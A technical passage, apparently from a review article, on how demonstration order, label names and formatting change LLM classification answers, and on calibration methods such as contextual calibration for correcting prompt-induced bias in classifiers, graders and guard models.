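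Individual answers changed even when the demonstrations moved from one position before the question to another. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On this task, moving the demonstrations from the start of the user message to the start of the system prompt changed more than 20% of the answers from a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters, and less than 10% of those from the version with 70 billion. Larger models were generally steadier in this study, though not on every task.

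### Which features of the prompt matter

To find out what makes a prompt stable, Wang and colleagues varied one feature of the prompt at a time on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using five datasets with two to five labels. With the standard prompt, the model was right 55.6% of the time. Sorting the demonstrations by label instead of mixing them changed 31% of its answers when the labels were in ascending order and 26% when they were in descending order.

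Using fewer grades helped more than any other change to the prompt, raising accuracy by at least 25 points and lowering every flip rate by at least 16. Merging five grades into three cut the flips between the mixed and ascending orders by 32 points, and keeping only negative and positive cut them by 47. This suggests that many flips on the five-grade scale were between neighbours such as "positive" and "very positive", which count the same as flips from one end of the scale to the other. Shorter prompts are unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Fewer grades meant fewer demonstrations, since each grade had five, but reducing these to three per grade lowered the flip rate between the same two orders by only 9 points.

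The names of the labels also mattered. Replacing the digits 1 to 5 with "Option_1" to "Option_5" raised accuracy by 6.5 points and lowered the flip rates for demonstration order and placement by 7 to 13 points. Replacing the digits with the words they stood for, such as "neutral", raised accuracy by 1.3 points but also raised the label-order flip rate by 59.5 points. This last increase is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues do not explain what reversing the labels involves when the labels are words. A digit can stand for either end of the scale, but "very positive" means the same wherever it appears in a list. The increase may come from how they converted the answers back to grades.

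Small changes in formatting had effects as large as those of the label names. Replacing the colon after "Sentence" and "Label" with a space or a tab raised the flip rate between the mixed and descending orders by 11 to 16 points, and phrasing the instruction as a question raised it by 20.5. These are averages, and the standard deviation for the question form was 16 points, so a developer cannot count on the same effect in a new task.

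Wang and colleagues also combined the features that worked best on Qwen3-8B and tried the combinations on three other models. They stress that the results transferred unevenly, which is true of most of their measures. But one combination, with neutral option names and a single demonstration per label, lowered the flip rates for demonstration order on all four models:

| Model | Ascending order, standard prompt | Ascending order, combination | Descending order, standard prompt | Descending order, combination |
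|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8% | 9.5% | 26.1% | 12.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 31.2% | 13.2% | 27.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | 16.8% | 11.7% | 18.1% | 13.6% |
| Granite-4-8B | 13.7% | 9.8% | 15.8% | 9.5% |

The combination raised accuracy by 6.7 points on Qwen3-8B and 2.5 on Ministral, and lowered it by less than a point on the other two models. But it also increased label-order flips on every model except Ministral. On Gemma3-12B, moving the demonstrations after the question changed 58% of the answers with the combination, up from 39% without it. A developer who always puts the demonstrations first and never renumbers the labels could accept both increases.

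### Why accuracy barely moves

The flip rates are compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, whose models' accuracy had a standard deviation of only about two percentage points when the order of the demonstrations changed. Accuracy can stay about the same while individual answers flip, because answers that become correct can offset answers that become wrong.

A rough calculation shows how much flipping such a small spread can hide. Suppose two orders of the same demonstrations give different answers on a share f of n test cases, and each change is equally likely to turn a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The difference in the number of correct answers then behaves like a random walk of f × n steps, with a standard deviation of √(f × n). Dividing by n gives the difference in accuracy, and dividing by √2 turns a difference between two orders into a spread around their average:

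spread of accuracy ≈ √( f / 2n )

Li and colleagues used 500 test cases. With that many cases, the formula gives a spread of 0.014 at a flip rate of 20%, and reaches the 0.0197 they measured at a flip rate of 39%. On tasks with many labels, even more answers could change, because switching from one wrong answer to another does not affect accuracy. Li and colleagues did not measure flips, so this does not show that their models flipped that often, but a spread of two points gives almost no information about how many answers changed.

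Among ten random orders, the best and the worst typically differ by about three standard deviations, or six points of accuracy here. Some combinations of model and task were much more sensitive than average. On the encyclopedia topics of DBPedia, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters had a standard deviation of 8.8 points from reordering the demonstrations alone and 13.2 points from changing them. GPT-5 nano, the only commercial model in the study, was more sensitive to the order of demonstrations (2.3 points) than to their choice (2.0), while most of the open models were slightly more sensitive to the choice. GPT-5 nano's order sensitivity was concentrated in two tasks, with 6.1 points on DBPedia and 3.8 on news topics, compared with about one point on three of the others.

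Other accuracy measurements appear just as stable. In *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues ran nearly 10,000 experiments on two Llama models and Mixtral, using equal numbers of demonstrations per label in five arrangements. They scored the models with F1, which combines what share of a label's cases a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. Averaged over four datasets, the best and worst arrangements differed by one to three points, but on one dataset of sarcastic tweets, the gap for the smaller Llama was seven points.

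Gao and Gao found the same pattern inside the model. When they reordered twelve demonstrations, their models' average margin in favour of the right label did not change, because the attention heads that increase the influence of late demonstrations and those that reduce it cancelled out. The margin could still have risen on some inputs and fallen on others.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured this cancelling question by question in GPT-5.5, a newer model than any Wang and colleagues tested. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions, rather than varying the demonstrations, and asked each question twenty times with and without them. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, overall accuracy changed by 0.3 points, but the probability of a correct answer to an individual question moved up or down by an average of 2.4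 points, after subtracting what chance would produce. In the tenth of questions where it dropped most, that probability fell by 10 points.

GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models Zhang and colleagues ran without reasoning. Mistral Large 3 lost 47 points on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions. The correlation between models was zero, so the questions that suffered in one model could not be used to predict those that would suffer in another. Results tended to change more on questions where a model was already unsure. This fits the idea that answers flip when their log-odds are close to zero, but the link was modest.

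A model's stated confidence is not a reliable warning that its answer depends on the order of its inputs. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) reordered answer options, documents and images for models that handle both text and images, and even the best model changed its answer in 13.4% of cases. The study checked the stated confidence of seven models, and in all seven it implied fewer changes than occurred. The mismatch ranged from 9 points for the best model to 62 for the worst.

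### Whether more demonstrations help

With enough demonstrations, their order matters less in simple classification. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) had Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, sort posts and search results into harmless ones and illicit promotion, such as advertisements for drugs, gambling or forged documents. They shuffled the same demonstrations several times. The standard deviation of F1 across orderings was 3.1 points with four demonstrations and 4.8 with eight, then fell to 1.5 with sixteen and 0.6 with 64. When the model had to choose among thirteen categories, the standard deviation stayed between 1.3 and 1.8 points regardless of the number of demonstrations.

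On reasoning tasks, adding demonstrations can make their order matter more. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) used demonstrations that include the steps leading to the answer, and compared five random orders of each set. As demonstrations were added, the spread in accuracy across orders stayed low in classification, as Wu and colleagues also found, but grew in mathematics and other reasoning tasks. The paper attributes this growth to the model building up a way of solving the problems as it processes the prompt, so that each worked solution affects what it learns from the next.

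Flip rates and accuracy again lead to different conclusions. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-8B, more demonstrations led to more flips. Going from five demonstrations per label to one reduced the flips from reordering by 17 points for the ascending order and 7 for the descending one, and it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Using no demonstrations raised accuracy by 7.1 points. These results may differ from Wu and colleagues' partly because the two studies compared different orders. Wang and colleagues sorted the demonstrations by label, while Wu and colleagues shuffled them at random. With two demonstrations of each label, a random shuffle puts all of one label before all of the other a third of the time, but with 32 of each it almost never does.

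A few demonstrations may be enough for simple tasks. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five open models of three to nine billion parameters on natural language inference and found that a few representative demonstrations matched or outperformed larger sets, though this varied with the model and dataset. When the prompt had only one demonstration, its label significantly affected most models' accuracy, and a demonstration in which the second sentence followed from the first worked best. The small GPT-3 often repeated the label of a single demonstration, and the choice of that label evidently still matters for small models released several years later.

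Demonstrations also do not reliably reduce sensitivity to other parts of the prompt. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models which of two answers a person would prefer, and then swapped the answers. The swap lowered GPT-4o's F1 from 0.53 to 0.50 without demonstrations and from 0.54 to 0.52 with three. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, demonstrations increased the drop from 0.05 to 0.07.

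### Yes-or-no verdicts from a grader

Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of demonstrations for each label in every prompt, so their results do not show whether current models are biased towards the majority label. Real prompts often have more demonstrations of one label than another. A common case is the prompt for a grader, a language model that compares another model's answer with a reference answer and accepts or rejects it. Researchers use graders to score benchmarks too large for people to mark, and they often include a few graded answers in the prompt as demonstrations.

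Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested how the mix of verdicts in these demonstrations affects a grader built on Llama-3.1-8B. The grader judged another model's answers to questions about short videos, 200 from each of two benchmarks, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. The answers stayed the same throughout, so only the demonstrations could change the verdicts. Two people also judged every answer without seeing the grader's verdict, and Claude Opus 4.7 decided where they disagreed. In the table, a false accept is an answer that the grader accepted and the human consensus rejected, and a false reject is the opposite.

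| Yes and No verdicts among the four demonstrations | NExT-QA: accepted | NExT-QA: false accepts / false rejects | MSVD-QA: accepted | MSVD-QA: false accepts / false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (set A) | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (set B) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |
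| Human consensus | 56.5% | – | 63.5% | – |

When the demonstrations contained three Yes verdicts and one No, the grader's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. The opposite mix did not lower acceptance. On the full NExT-QA test set, the grader accepted 82.2% of answers with the Yes-heavy set and an average of 55.4% with the other three sets. A team that switched to the Yes-heavy set between two versions of a product could report a gain of about 27 points that came from the demonstrations rather than the product.

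Checking the grader's accuracy would not have exposed the problem. The table implies that its verdicts on NExT-QA matched the human consensus 63.5% of the time with the Yes-heavy set, and between 59% and 68.5% of the time with the others. The Yes-heavy set added false accepts but removed almost as many false rejects. A grader with the right acceptance rate can also be unreliable on individual answers, since even with balanced demonstrations about a third or more of its verdicts were wrong.

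Ahmad and colleagues attribute the one-sided effect to a bias towards Yes that the grader has even without demonstrations. Yes-heavy demonstrations add to this bias, while No-heavy ones must first cancel it. Their own results fit this explanation poorly, because with balanced demonstrations the grader accepted about as many answers as people did, and it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers equally often.

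An offset of the same size in both directions could produce the same result if the borderline answers were mostly rejections. Suppose that with balanced demonstrations, 55 of 100 answers have log-odds of acceptance above 0.8, 30 lie between −0.6 and zero, and 15 are below −0.8. Three Yes verdicts out of four justify a shift of 0.69 by the rule for base rates given earlier. Adding 0.69 to every answer raises acceptance from 55 to 85, while subtracting 0.69 leaves it at 55. Ahmad and colleagues did not record the probabilities of Yes and No, so neither explanation can be checked yet.

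The experiment has other weaknesses. It used only one set of four demonstrations for each lopsided mix, and the same sets for both benchmarks, so some other feature of the Yes-heavy set could explain the result. That set had two questions about the order of events and one about causes, while the other sets had one and two, respectively. Ahmad and colleagues think this difference is unlikely to be the cause, because the grader's acceptance rate differed by only about nine points between question types. The sets may also differ in which verdict comes last, in which case recency bias would contribute to the result.

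In a further check using prompts with a single demonstration, acceptance was 5 points higher on NExT-QA and 7 points higher on MSVD-QA when the demonstration's verdict was Yes rather than No. This is consistent with the earlier result, but the comparison uses only two demonstrations of each kind, and on NExT-QA one of the Yes demonstrations gave slightly lower acceptance than one of the No demonstrations.

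The choice of a single demonstration also had a large effect. Across five draws, acceptance on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%. Adding one demonstration raised acceptance by 16 points in the best draw but by only 6 points on average, and five draws are too few to distinguish that average from no improvement. The model that wrote the answers also saw the demonstration in this test, so the range reflects changes in both the answers and the grading.

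### The label nearest the post

In content moderation, recency bias can affect how often a model removes harmless posts (false positives) or leaves illicit ones up (false negatives), and these errors have different consequences. Wu and colleagues grouped the demonstrations in their moderation prompts by label and varied which group came next to the post being judged. The model flagged substantially more harmless posts when the illicit demonstrations were nearest. Placing the harmless ones nearest sharply reduced false positives but risked missing more illicit posts, so the order of the demonstrations acted like an unintended decision threshold.

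Labels of either kind were better than none. When Wu and colleagues removed the labels from 32 demonstrations, the share of harmless posts that the model flagged rose from 8% to 42%, and the model did worse than with no demonstrations. The unlabelled posts, half of them illicit, apparently biased the model towards flagging.

Szczęsny and colleagues found a milder recency effect that developers could use. In a set of tweets labeled by emotion, only 9% expressed optimism, and models given randomly drawn demonstrations often missed them. Using equal numbers of demonstrations per emotion raised the F1 score for optimism from 0.57 to 0.62 on the smaller Llama and from 0.44 to 0.50 on Mixtral, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Grouping the demonstrations by emotion and putting optimism last raised the score by about another 0.01 on each model.

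In the moderation prompts with 32 or more demonstrations, grouping the examples by label lowered accuracy compared with a mixed order, even though random shuffles made little difference. A developer who tests a long moderation prompt only by shuffling it could conclude that order no longer matters, and then deploy a version that lists all the harmless examples first and all the illicit ones last.

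## Correcting with a content-free input

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration, a way to measure and remove a prompt's offset using no labelled data beyond the demonstrations. The developer replaces the test case with a content-free input (one with nothing to judge, such as "N/A"), leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, and records how the model divides its probability among the labels. The correction applies only to the prompt it came from, so the developer must measure again after changing the demonstrations, their order or the format.

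### The procedure

1. Keep the instruction, demonstrations and format exactly as they are.
2. Replace the test case with "N/A", then with "[MASK]" (a marker that some language models use for a hidden word), then with the empty string.
3. Record the label probabilities for each of the three, rescaled to add up to one, and average them.
4. For each real case, divide the probability of each label by that label's average.
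5. Choose the label with the largest result.

The measurement takes three extra runs of the model per prompt, and the correction is one division per label. The method requires access to the model's label probabilities. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2024) did not have this access for Google's PaLM 2, so they could not apply the method to it in *LAMPO*.

Zhao and colleagues write the correction as a formula, in which p is the list of label probabilities for a case and p_cf is the average list for the content-free inputs:

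q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p_cf)^-1 and b = 0

Here, W divides each label's probability by that label's entry in p_cf. The term b, which could add a constant to each label's score, is zero. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their ranking, so the model's answer is the label with the largest p / p_cf. Researchers usually fit W and b to labelled cases, but Zhao and colleagues chose the values that give every label the same score on the content-free input.

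For tasks where any word can be the answer, they corrected only the first token. Subtracting p_cf worked better there than dividing by it, perhaps because division inflates the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

With the two demonstrations shown earlier, GPT-3 put 61.8% on Positive for "N/A", which leaves 38.2% for Negative. Suppose it then gives a new review 56% for Positive and 44% for Negative. Using "N/A" as the only dummy, the correction is:

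Positive: 0.56 / 0.618 = 0.906

Negative: 0.44 / 0.382 = 1.152

Negative is now larger, so the answer flips. Rescaling the two numbers to add up to one puts Positive at 44%.

The same step can be written as a subtraction of log-odds. The review's log-odds are ln(0.56 / 0.44), or 0.24, and the log-odds for "N/A" are 0.48. The difference is −0.24, which again corresponds to 44% Positive. Subtracting the same 0.48 from every review's log-odds raises the threshold for Positive from 50% to 61.8%.

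### Results on GPT-3 and later models

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three sizes of GPT-3 and on GPT-2, with up to eight demonstrations per prompt. They drew five random sets of demonstrations for each task and did not balance the labels. The table includes some of the largest gains, two cases with little or no change, and the largest loss. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the five sets.

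| Task and model | Demonstrations | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia), GPT-3 175B | 0 | 22.0% | 59.7% |
| News topics (AGNews), GPT-3 175B | 4 | 61.0% ± 10.9 | 85.9% ± 1.3 |
| Film reviews (SST-2), GPT-3 2.7B | 8 | 54.0% ± 4.3 | 82.0% ± 5.5 |
| Film reviews (SST-2), GPT-3 175B | 8 | 95.6% ± 1.0 | 95.3% ± 0.7 |
| Whether a statement follows from a text (RTE), GPT-3 175B | 0 | 57.8% | 57.8% |
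| The same question with three labels (CB), GPT-2 | 0 | 44.6% | 17.9% |

Zhao and colleagues put the largest gain at 30 points, but accuracy on encyclopedia topics rose by 37.7. On news topics without demonstrations, the corrected 2.7-billion-parameter model beat the uncorrected 175-billion one by 19 points. With four demonstrations, the correction also made accuracy on that task depend much less on which demonstrations were chosen. The large model already classified about 95% of film reviews correctly, so it had little room to improve. GPT-2 scored 17.9% after correction on a task with three labels, well below the 33% expected from guessing, so the correction pushed it towards wrong answers. With four or eight demonstrations, GPT-2 gained about 15 points on the same task.

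A model can do worse with one demonstration than with none, and the correction only partly solved this problem. Zhao and colleagues report that it removed the drop in three of four cases, but their figures for the small GPT-3 are less favourable. A 10-point drop on encyclopedia topics became a 23-point gain. The drop shrank to 3.6 points on news topics and 2.0 points on question types, but grew from 11 points to 17 on CB.

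Zhao and colleagues used labelled data to search for the best possible diagonal W, to find out how much accuracy a correction of this form could recover. They compared contextual calibration with this optimum on only one dataset, of news topics, using the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contextual calibration came close to the optimum without using the labelled data.

Results on newer models are mixed. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested the method on Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, using an instruction and two demonstrations in the prompt. Accuracy rose by 6.6 to 11.8 points on four sets of yes-or-no questions but fell by 9.5 to 14.0 points on four groups of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The version trained to follow instructions changed much less, gaining at most 3.2 points on the yes-or-no questions and losing at most 1.7 on the multiple-choice questions. Wang and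 colleagues found that the method did not reduce the flips caused by reversing the label order.

### Choosing the dummy input

Zhao and colleagues compared several dummy inputs on film reviews with one demonstration and on news topics with none:

| Dummy input | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| "the man." | 79.4% | 62.0% |
| Two strings of random characters | 79.3%, 78.4% | 64.5%, 65.5% |
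| Average of "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string | 79.0% | 66.5% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| "[MASK]" | 74.5% | 63.8% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| Empty string | 72.9% | 64.7% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| No correction | 66.5% | 48.5% |

Correcting with any of the dummy inputs was better than no correction, but accuracy on film reviews varied by ten points depending on which one was used. The best dummy for film reviews, "the man.", was one of the weaker ones for news topics. At least some of the dummies must therefore have carried evidence about the label, because otherwise they would all have produced the same label probabilities and the same accuracy.

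Averaging "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string worked better than using any one of them alone. With two labels, the average puts the threshold between the lowest and highest of the three. It can normally beat all of them only if some inputs correct too much and others too little, so that their errors partly cancel. Zhao and colleagues chose this combination because it did best on news topics and then used it for every other task, so the news result slightly overstates how well the method works.

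A developer can check the assumption that a dummy carries no evidence by running several dummies and comparing their log-odds. Large differences mean that at least some of them carry evidence about the label. Similar log-odds don't confirm the assumption, because all the dummies could favour the same label. For example, when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Zhou and colleagues found that replacing both sentences with "N/A" biases the model towards answering that it does. Fei and colleagues instead used random words from the task's own texts, to capture the bias that comes from the subject matter.

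Even a single word can greatly change a model's prediction. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied guard models, which screen users' messages and assistants' replies for harmful content, in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Meta's Llama Guard gave a message consisting of one space a 75.5% probability of being safe, but only 18.2% when the message was the word "unsafe".

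The content-free input also has to replace the whole case being judged, because any real content left in it can still affect the model's answer. Liu and colleagues asked three versions of Llama Guard to judge blank replies to real requests. The average probability of "safe" was about 62% for harmless requests but only 16% to 29% for harmful ones.

### When one answer should be the default

Contextual calibration assumes that the right response to a dummy input is an even split between the labels. This is reasonable for film reviews that are half positive and half negative. But as Qin and colleagues point out, a blank input often has a right answer. A blank post is not hateful, and a blank review is neutral if "neutral" is one of the labels. Similarly, an assistant that receives an empty message has no reason to call a tool, so a strong lean against calling one is correct.

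Suppose a moderation model gives a blank post a 95% probability of being harmless, and a post about gardening 93%. Dividing the gardening post's probabilities by the blank post's gives 0.93 / 0.95 = 0.98 for "harmless" and 0.07 / 0.05 = 1.40 for "hateful". Rescaled to sum to 1, these give the gardening post a 41% probability of being harmless, so the model flags it. A post passes only if the model originally gave it a lower probability of being hateful than it gave the blank post.

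Qin and colleagues found losses of this kind with Flan-T5-XXL, an open Google model, using five demonstrations per label. They scored the first two tasks with F1, averaged over the labels, and the other two with accuracy:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 54.5 | 30.7 |
| Offensive posts | 80.6 | 59.8 |
| Sentiment of tweets, three grades | 59.0 | 50.5 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, five grades | 33.1 | 53.4 |

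If hateful and harmless posts are equally common, a model that gives every post the same label scores 33, so the corrected model was about as useful as a constant answer. But some of the difference may come from how Qin and colleagues read the answers, because they took the uncorrected ones from the text the model wrote and the corrected ones from its label probabilities. They use this change of method to explain the gain on film reviews, which have a "neutral" grade and should have suffered too. On that task the model often made errors when writing out its answer, and scoring the labels directly avoided them.

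Most guard models also treat a blank message as safe, which is a sensible default. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, WildGuard gave a blank message a 99.5% probability of being safe, and Llama Guard 2 gave it 98.9%. If a developer corrected WildGuard this way, it would block every message it considered less than 99.5% likely to be safe. These guards work from an instruction rather than demonstrations, so these results are evidence about the even-split assumption, not about how demonstrations bias a model.

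Liu and colleagues measured how the correction affected confidence calibration in six guard models, using seven sets of user messages. The average calibration error fell by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points for five of the models but rose from 14.4% to 24.1% for WildGuard. The researchers conclude that the method works well for screening user messages.

The choice of test sets favours this conclusion, because two of the seven contain only harmful messages. A guard that labels every message harmful with high confidence has almost no calibration error on such a set, and WildGuard's error on these two fell to 0.2% and 0.1%. On ToxicChat, where 87% of the messages are harmless, WildGuard's error rose from 19.8% to 39.0%. Without the two all-harmful sets, the correction raises the average error of Llama Guard 2 from 20.7% to 22.0% and that of Llama Guard 3 from 19.2% to 19.9%, though it still lowers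 that of the original Llama Guard.

Temperature scaling is a safer choice for someone who only wants more reliable confidence figures. Wang (2023) explains in *Calibration in Deep Learning* that the method divides the model's raw score for every label by one number, fitted on labelled cases. With two labels, this divides the log-odds by that number. Confidence rises or falls for all predictions together, but none of the answers change, so a guard that calls a blank message safe still does.

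Contextual calibration can also keep a default answer if the developer replaces the even split with another target. The developer subtracts the measured log-odds for a blank input and adds the target log-odds. In the moderation example, the log-odds for "harmless" are 2.59 for the gardening post and 2.94 for the blank post. If the developer decides that a blank post should have a 90% probability of being harmless, or 2.20 in log-odds, the corrected value for the gardening post is 2.59 − 2.94 + 2.20 = 1.85. This gives it an 86% probability of being harmless, so it passes. The developer has to set the target from knowledge of the task, such as the share of hateful posts in real traffic, because the model's response to "N/A" contains no information about what the target should be.

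### When "N/A" misjudges the offset

The method also assumes that the prompt shifts every input by the same amount, and that the content-free input is shifted by this amount too. Suppose instead that a prompt adds 0.9 to the log-odds for long reviews and 0.1 for short ones. "N/A" is very short, so its offset might be 0.1. Subtracting this would correct the short reviews but leave the long ones with an offset of 0.8.

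Guo and Yuan tested contextual calibration on 45 cases of label collapse with two labels and eight demonstrations. It restored a reasonable balance in 16 of them. With four labels, it did so in only 49 of 894 cases. Subtracting the test inputs' average log-odds instead restored balance in all 45 two-label cases. So the test inputs did share a common offset, but the dummy inputs often gave a poor estimate of its size.

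For the 38 most severe cases, Guo and Yuan compared the model's lean on the dummies with its average lean on real inputs. When the lean on the dummies was less than 55% of the real lean, the correction worked in none of the 18 cases. When it was at least 80%, the correction worked in four of five. For example, if the average lean on real inputs is 6 in log-odds and the lean on the dummies is 3, the correction leaves a lean of 3, and the model still gives the favoured label a 95% probability on a typical input.

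With the labels "circle" and "square", the dummy inputs captured 95% of Llama-3's bias, and the correction reduced its "circle" answers from 100% to 49%. For the diffusion model LLaDA, they captured 69% of the bias, and the model still answered "circle" every time after the correction. The correction could also stop working as the prompt grew. With the labels "positive" and "negative", it kept LLaDA's answers nearly balanced with up to 16 demonstrations, but with 24 the model again answered "positive" every time.

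A model can also show a bias on dummy inputs that it does not show on real questions, and correcting for it can then bias its real answers. In tests by Bhatt and Ivanova, Llama 3.1 spread its answers to social science questions almost evenly over the four options before the correction. Changing about 4% of the answers would have made the spread exactly even. After the correction, 39% would have had to change, and accuracy had fallen from 69.7% to 55.7%. One possible reason is that a model relies far more on the prompt when it has no question to answer than when it knows the answer. It may, for instance, repeat a letter from the two demonstrations.

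Subtracting the bias can also remove useful information when the demonstrations are chosen to match the case. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had two open models classify computer log excerpts as normal or anomalous. Half of the excerpts were anomalous, and the researchers counted a set-up as one-sided if the model flagged fewer than 15% or more than 85% of all excerpts as anomalous. With two fixed demonstrations, the correction reduced the number of one-sided set-ups from six to five out of eight. When the demonstrations were the three most similar past incidents, the correction increased the number from zero to two out of eight.

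Patel and colleagues do not establish why this happened, but the labels of similar incidents are evidence about the new one. If all three of the closest matches were anomalies, the model should assign a higher probability to "anomalous". The same three demonstrations followed by "N/A" would probably also raise that probability, and contextual calibration would subtract the increase as if it were a bias.

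## Other ways to estimate the bias to be removed

The content-free input fails most clearly when a model has to compare two texts. In the QNLI test set, for example, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question ("entailment") or not. Replacing both the question and the sentence with "N/A" makes them identical, and Zhou and colleagues think this is why the model favours "entailment" for the dummy pair. The correction then subtracts a bias that comes from the dummy text rather than the prompt. The effect on accuracy varied by model. With one demonstration per label, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, the smallest of three Google models in the study, from 81.2% to 56.9%, but raised that of the largest, PaLM 2-L, from 64.7% to 69.7%.

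Later methods keep the arithmetic and replace the dummy. Because dividing probabilities amounts to subtracting their logarithms, every method of this form reduces, with two labels, to a rule that Guo and Yuan spell out:

answer Positive if log-odds of the case > c

The methods differ mainly in how they obtain c, the estimated offset. Contextual calibration uses the log-odds of the dummy input, and PriDe, a method for multiple-choice questions, estimates the offset by reordering the options. Zhou and colleagues draw some corrections as rotating the boundary between the labels and others as shifting it, but when two probabilities add up to one, both amount to moving a threshold.

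### An answer's probability without the question

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) examines multiple-choice questions whose answers are phrases. One question asks what a person who wants to be submerged in water should use, and offers "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so much of it goes to "Bathtub", which is not an option. The correct answer, "Whirlpool bath", is a rare phrase and can get a lower probability than a common wrong answer. Wording alone can change the probability a lot. GPT-3 assigned a log-probability of about −20 to "it was 3:30AM" as the reason a bar closed, and about −16 to "it was 3 AM", which makes the first roughly fifty times less likely.

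Their score divides out how common the wording is:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | short domain string)

The score is an answer's probability after the question divided by its probability after the domain string, which is usually the end of the prompt, such as "because" in "The bar closed because". The logarithm of the score is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely the answer is after the question than after the domain string alone. Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0004 after the question and 0.00001 after the domain string, while "Puddle" has 0.002 and 0.001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but "Whirlpool bath" scores 40 and "Puddle" scores 2. The method requires one extra run of the model per answer, and a developer can reuse the results if the answers never change.

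Without demonstrations, this division raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question. On the easier part of another science test, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues found that many of the right answers there were stock phrases. Common answers were therefore more likely to be right, and the division removed this evidence for them.

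Most of these tests used no demonstrations, and the method is poorly suited to removing the bias that demonstrations cause. Guo and Yuan tried a variant that takes c from the same case without demonstrations, and it restored balance in only 4 of their 45 instances of label collapse. Subtracting this c leaves the demonstrations' bias in place and removes part of the evidence the model should use, because c is computed from the case alone.

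### Random words from the task's own texts

The domain-context calibration of Fei and colleagues keeps the demonstrations and replaces "N/A" with nonsense from the right domain. The developer pools the words of unlabelled texts, draws as many at random as an average text contains, and puts them where the case would go. After twenty such draws, the label probabilities are averaged and used as before:

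choose the label with the largest P(label | case, prompt) / average P(label | random words, prompt)

After this correction, a tweet in the hate-speech data described earlier needs a probability above 95% to count as hateful. On three tweet-classification tasks with eight demonstrations, the correction raised GPT-J's average score from 50.8 to 64.2 and GPT-3's from 47.4 to 61.8. Contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's score to 48.4. The correction helped OpenAI's instruction-trained text-davinci-002 less when the prompt included a written instruction, raising its score from 64.1 to 68.1, compared with 58.5 to 71.9 without one.

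Fei and colleagues also tested which parts of the change mattered. Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word helped, because "N/A" biased GPT-J's corrections towards the positive label on sentiment tasks. Using more words helped further, but the dummy's length had to suit the length of the task's texts. This supports the suspicion that a short dummy gives a poor estimate of the offset for long inputs. Taking the words from the task's own texts brought another large improvement.

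The method needs twenty extra runs for each prompt, and it does not solve the problem with sentence pairs. On QNLI it lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy from 81.2% to 65.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model picks up accidental relations between the random words and the demonstrations. The method's advantage also depends on the subject matter. In Guo and Yuan's tests, which used film reviews and statements about safety, it repaired 16 of the 45 collapsed cases, the same number as contextual calibration.

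Calibrating with random words can also remove too much when one label dominates the collection. If nine tenths of a shop's messages are complaints, most of the pooled words come from complaints. The model's lean towards "complaint" is then partly correct, but the method subtracts all of it.

### Clusters of the model's own outputs

In *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2022) run the model on a small set of unlabelled real cases instead of dummy inputs and look for clusters in its outputs. Even a biased model tends to give positive reviews higher log-odds than negative ones, so the two kinds of review form two clusters, although both may lie on the same side of zero.

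For each case, the method records a list x of the log-probabilities of all the labels. It then fits a mixture of bell-shaped Gaussian distributions, one per label:

P(x) = α₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + α₂ N(x; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Each cluster has a centre μ, a spread Σ and a share of the cases α. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which cluster each case belongs to and recomputing the clusters. Because the result depends on the starting point, Han and colleagues run the procedure 100 times. The clusters start without labels, so the method chooses the pairing of clusters and labels with the highest total log-probability at the centres. Of the 100 fits, it keeps the one with the highest total. A new case gets the label of the cluster that best fits its output.

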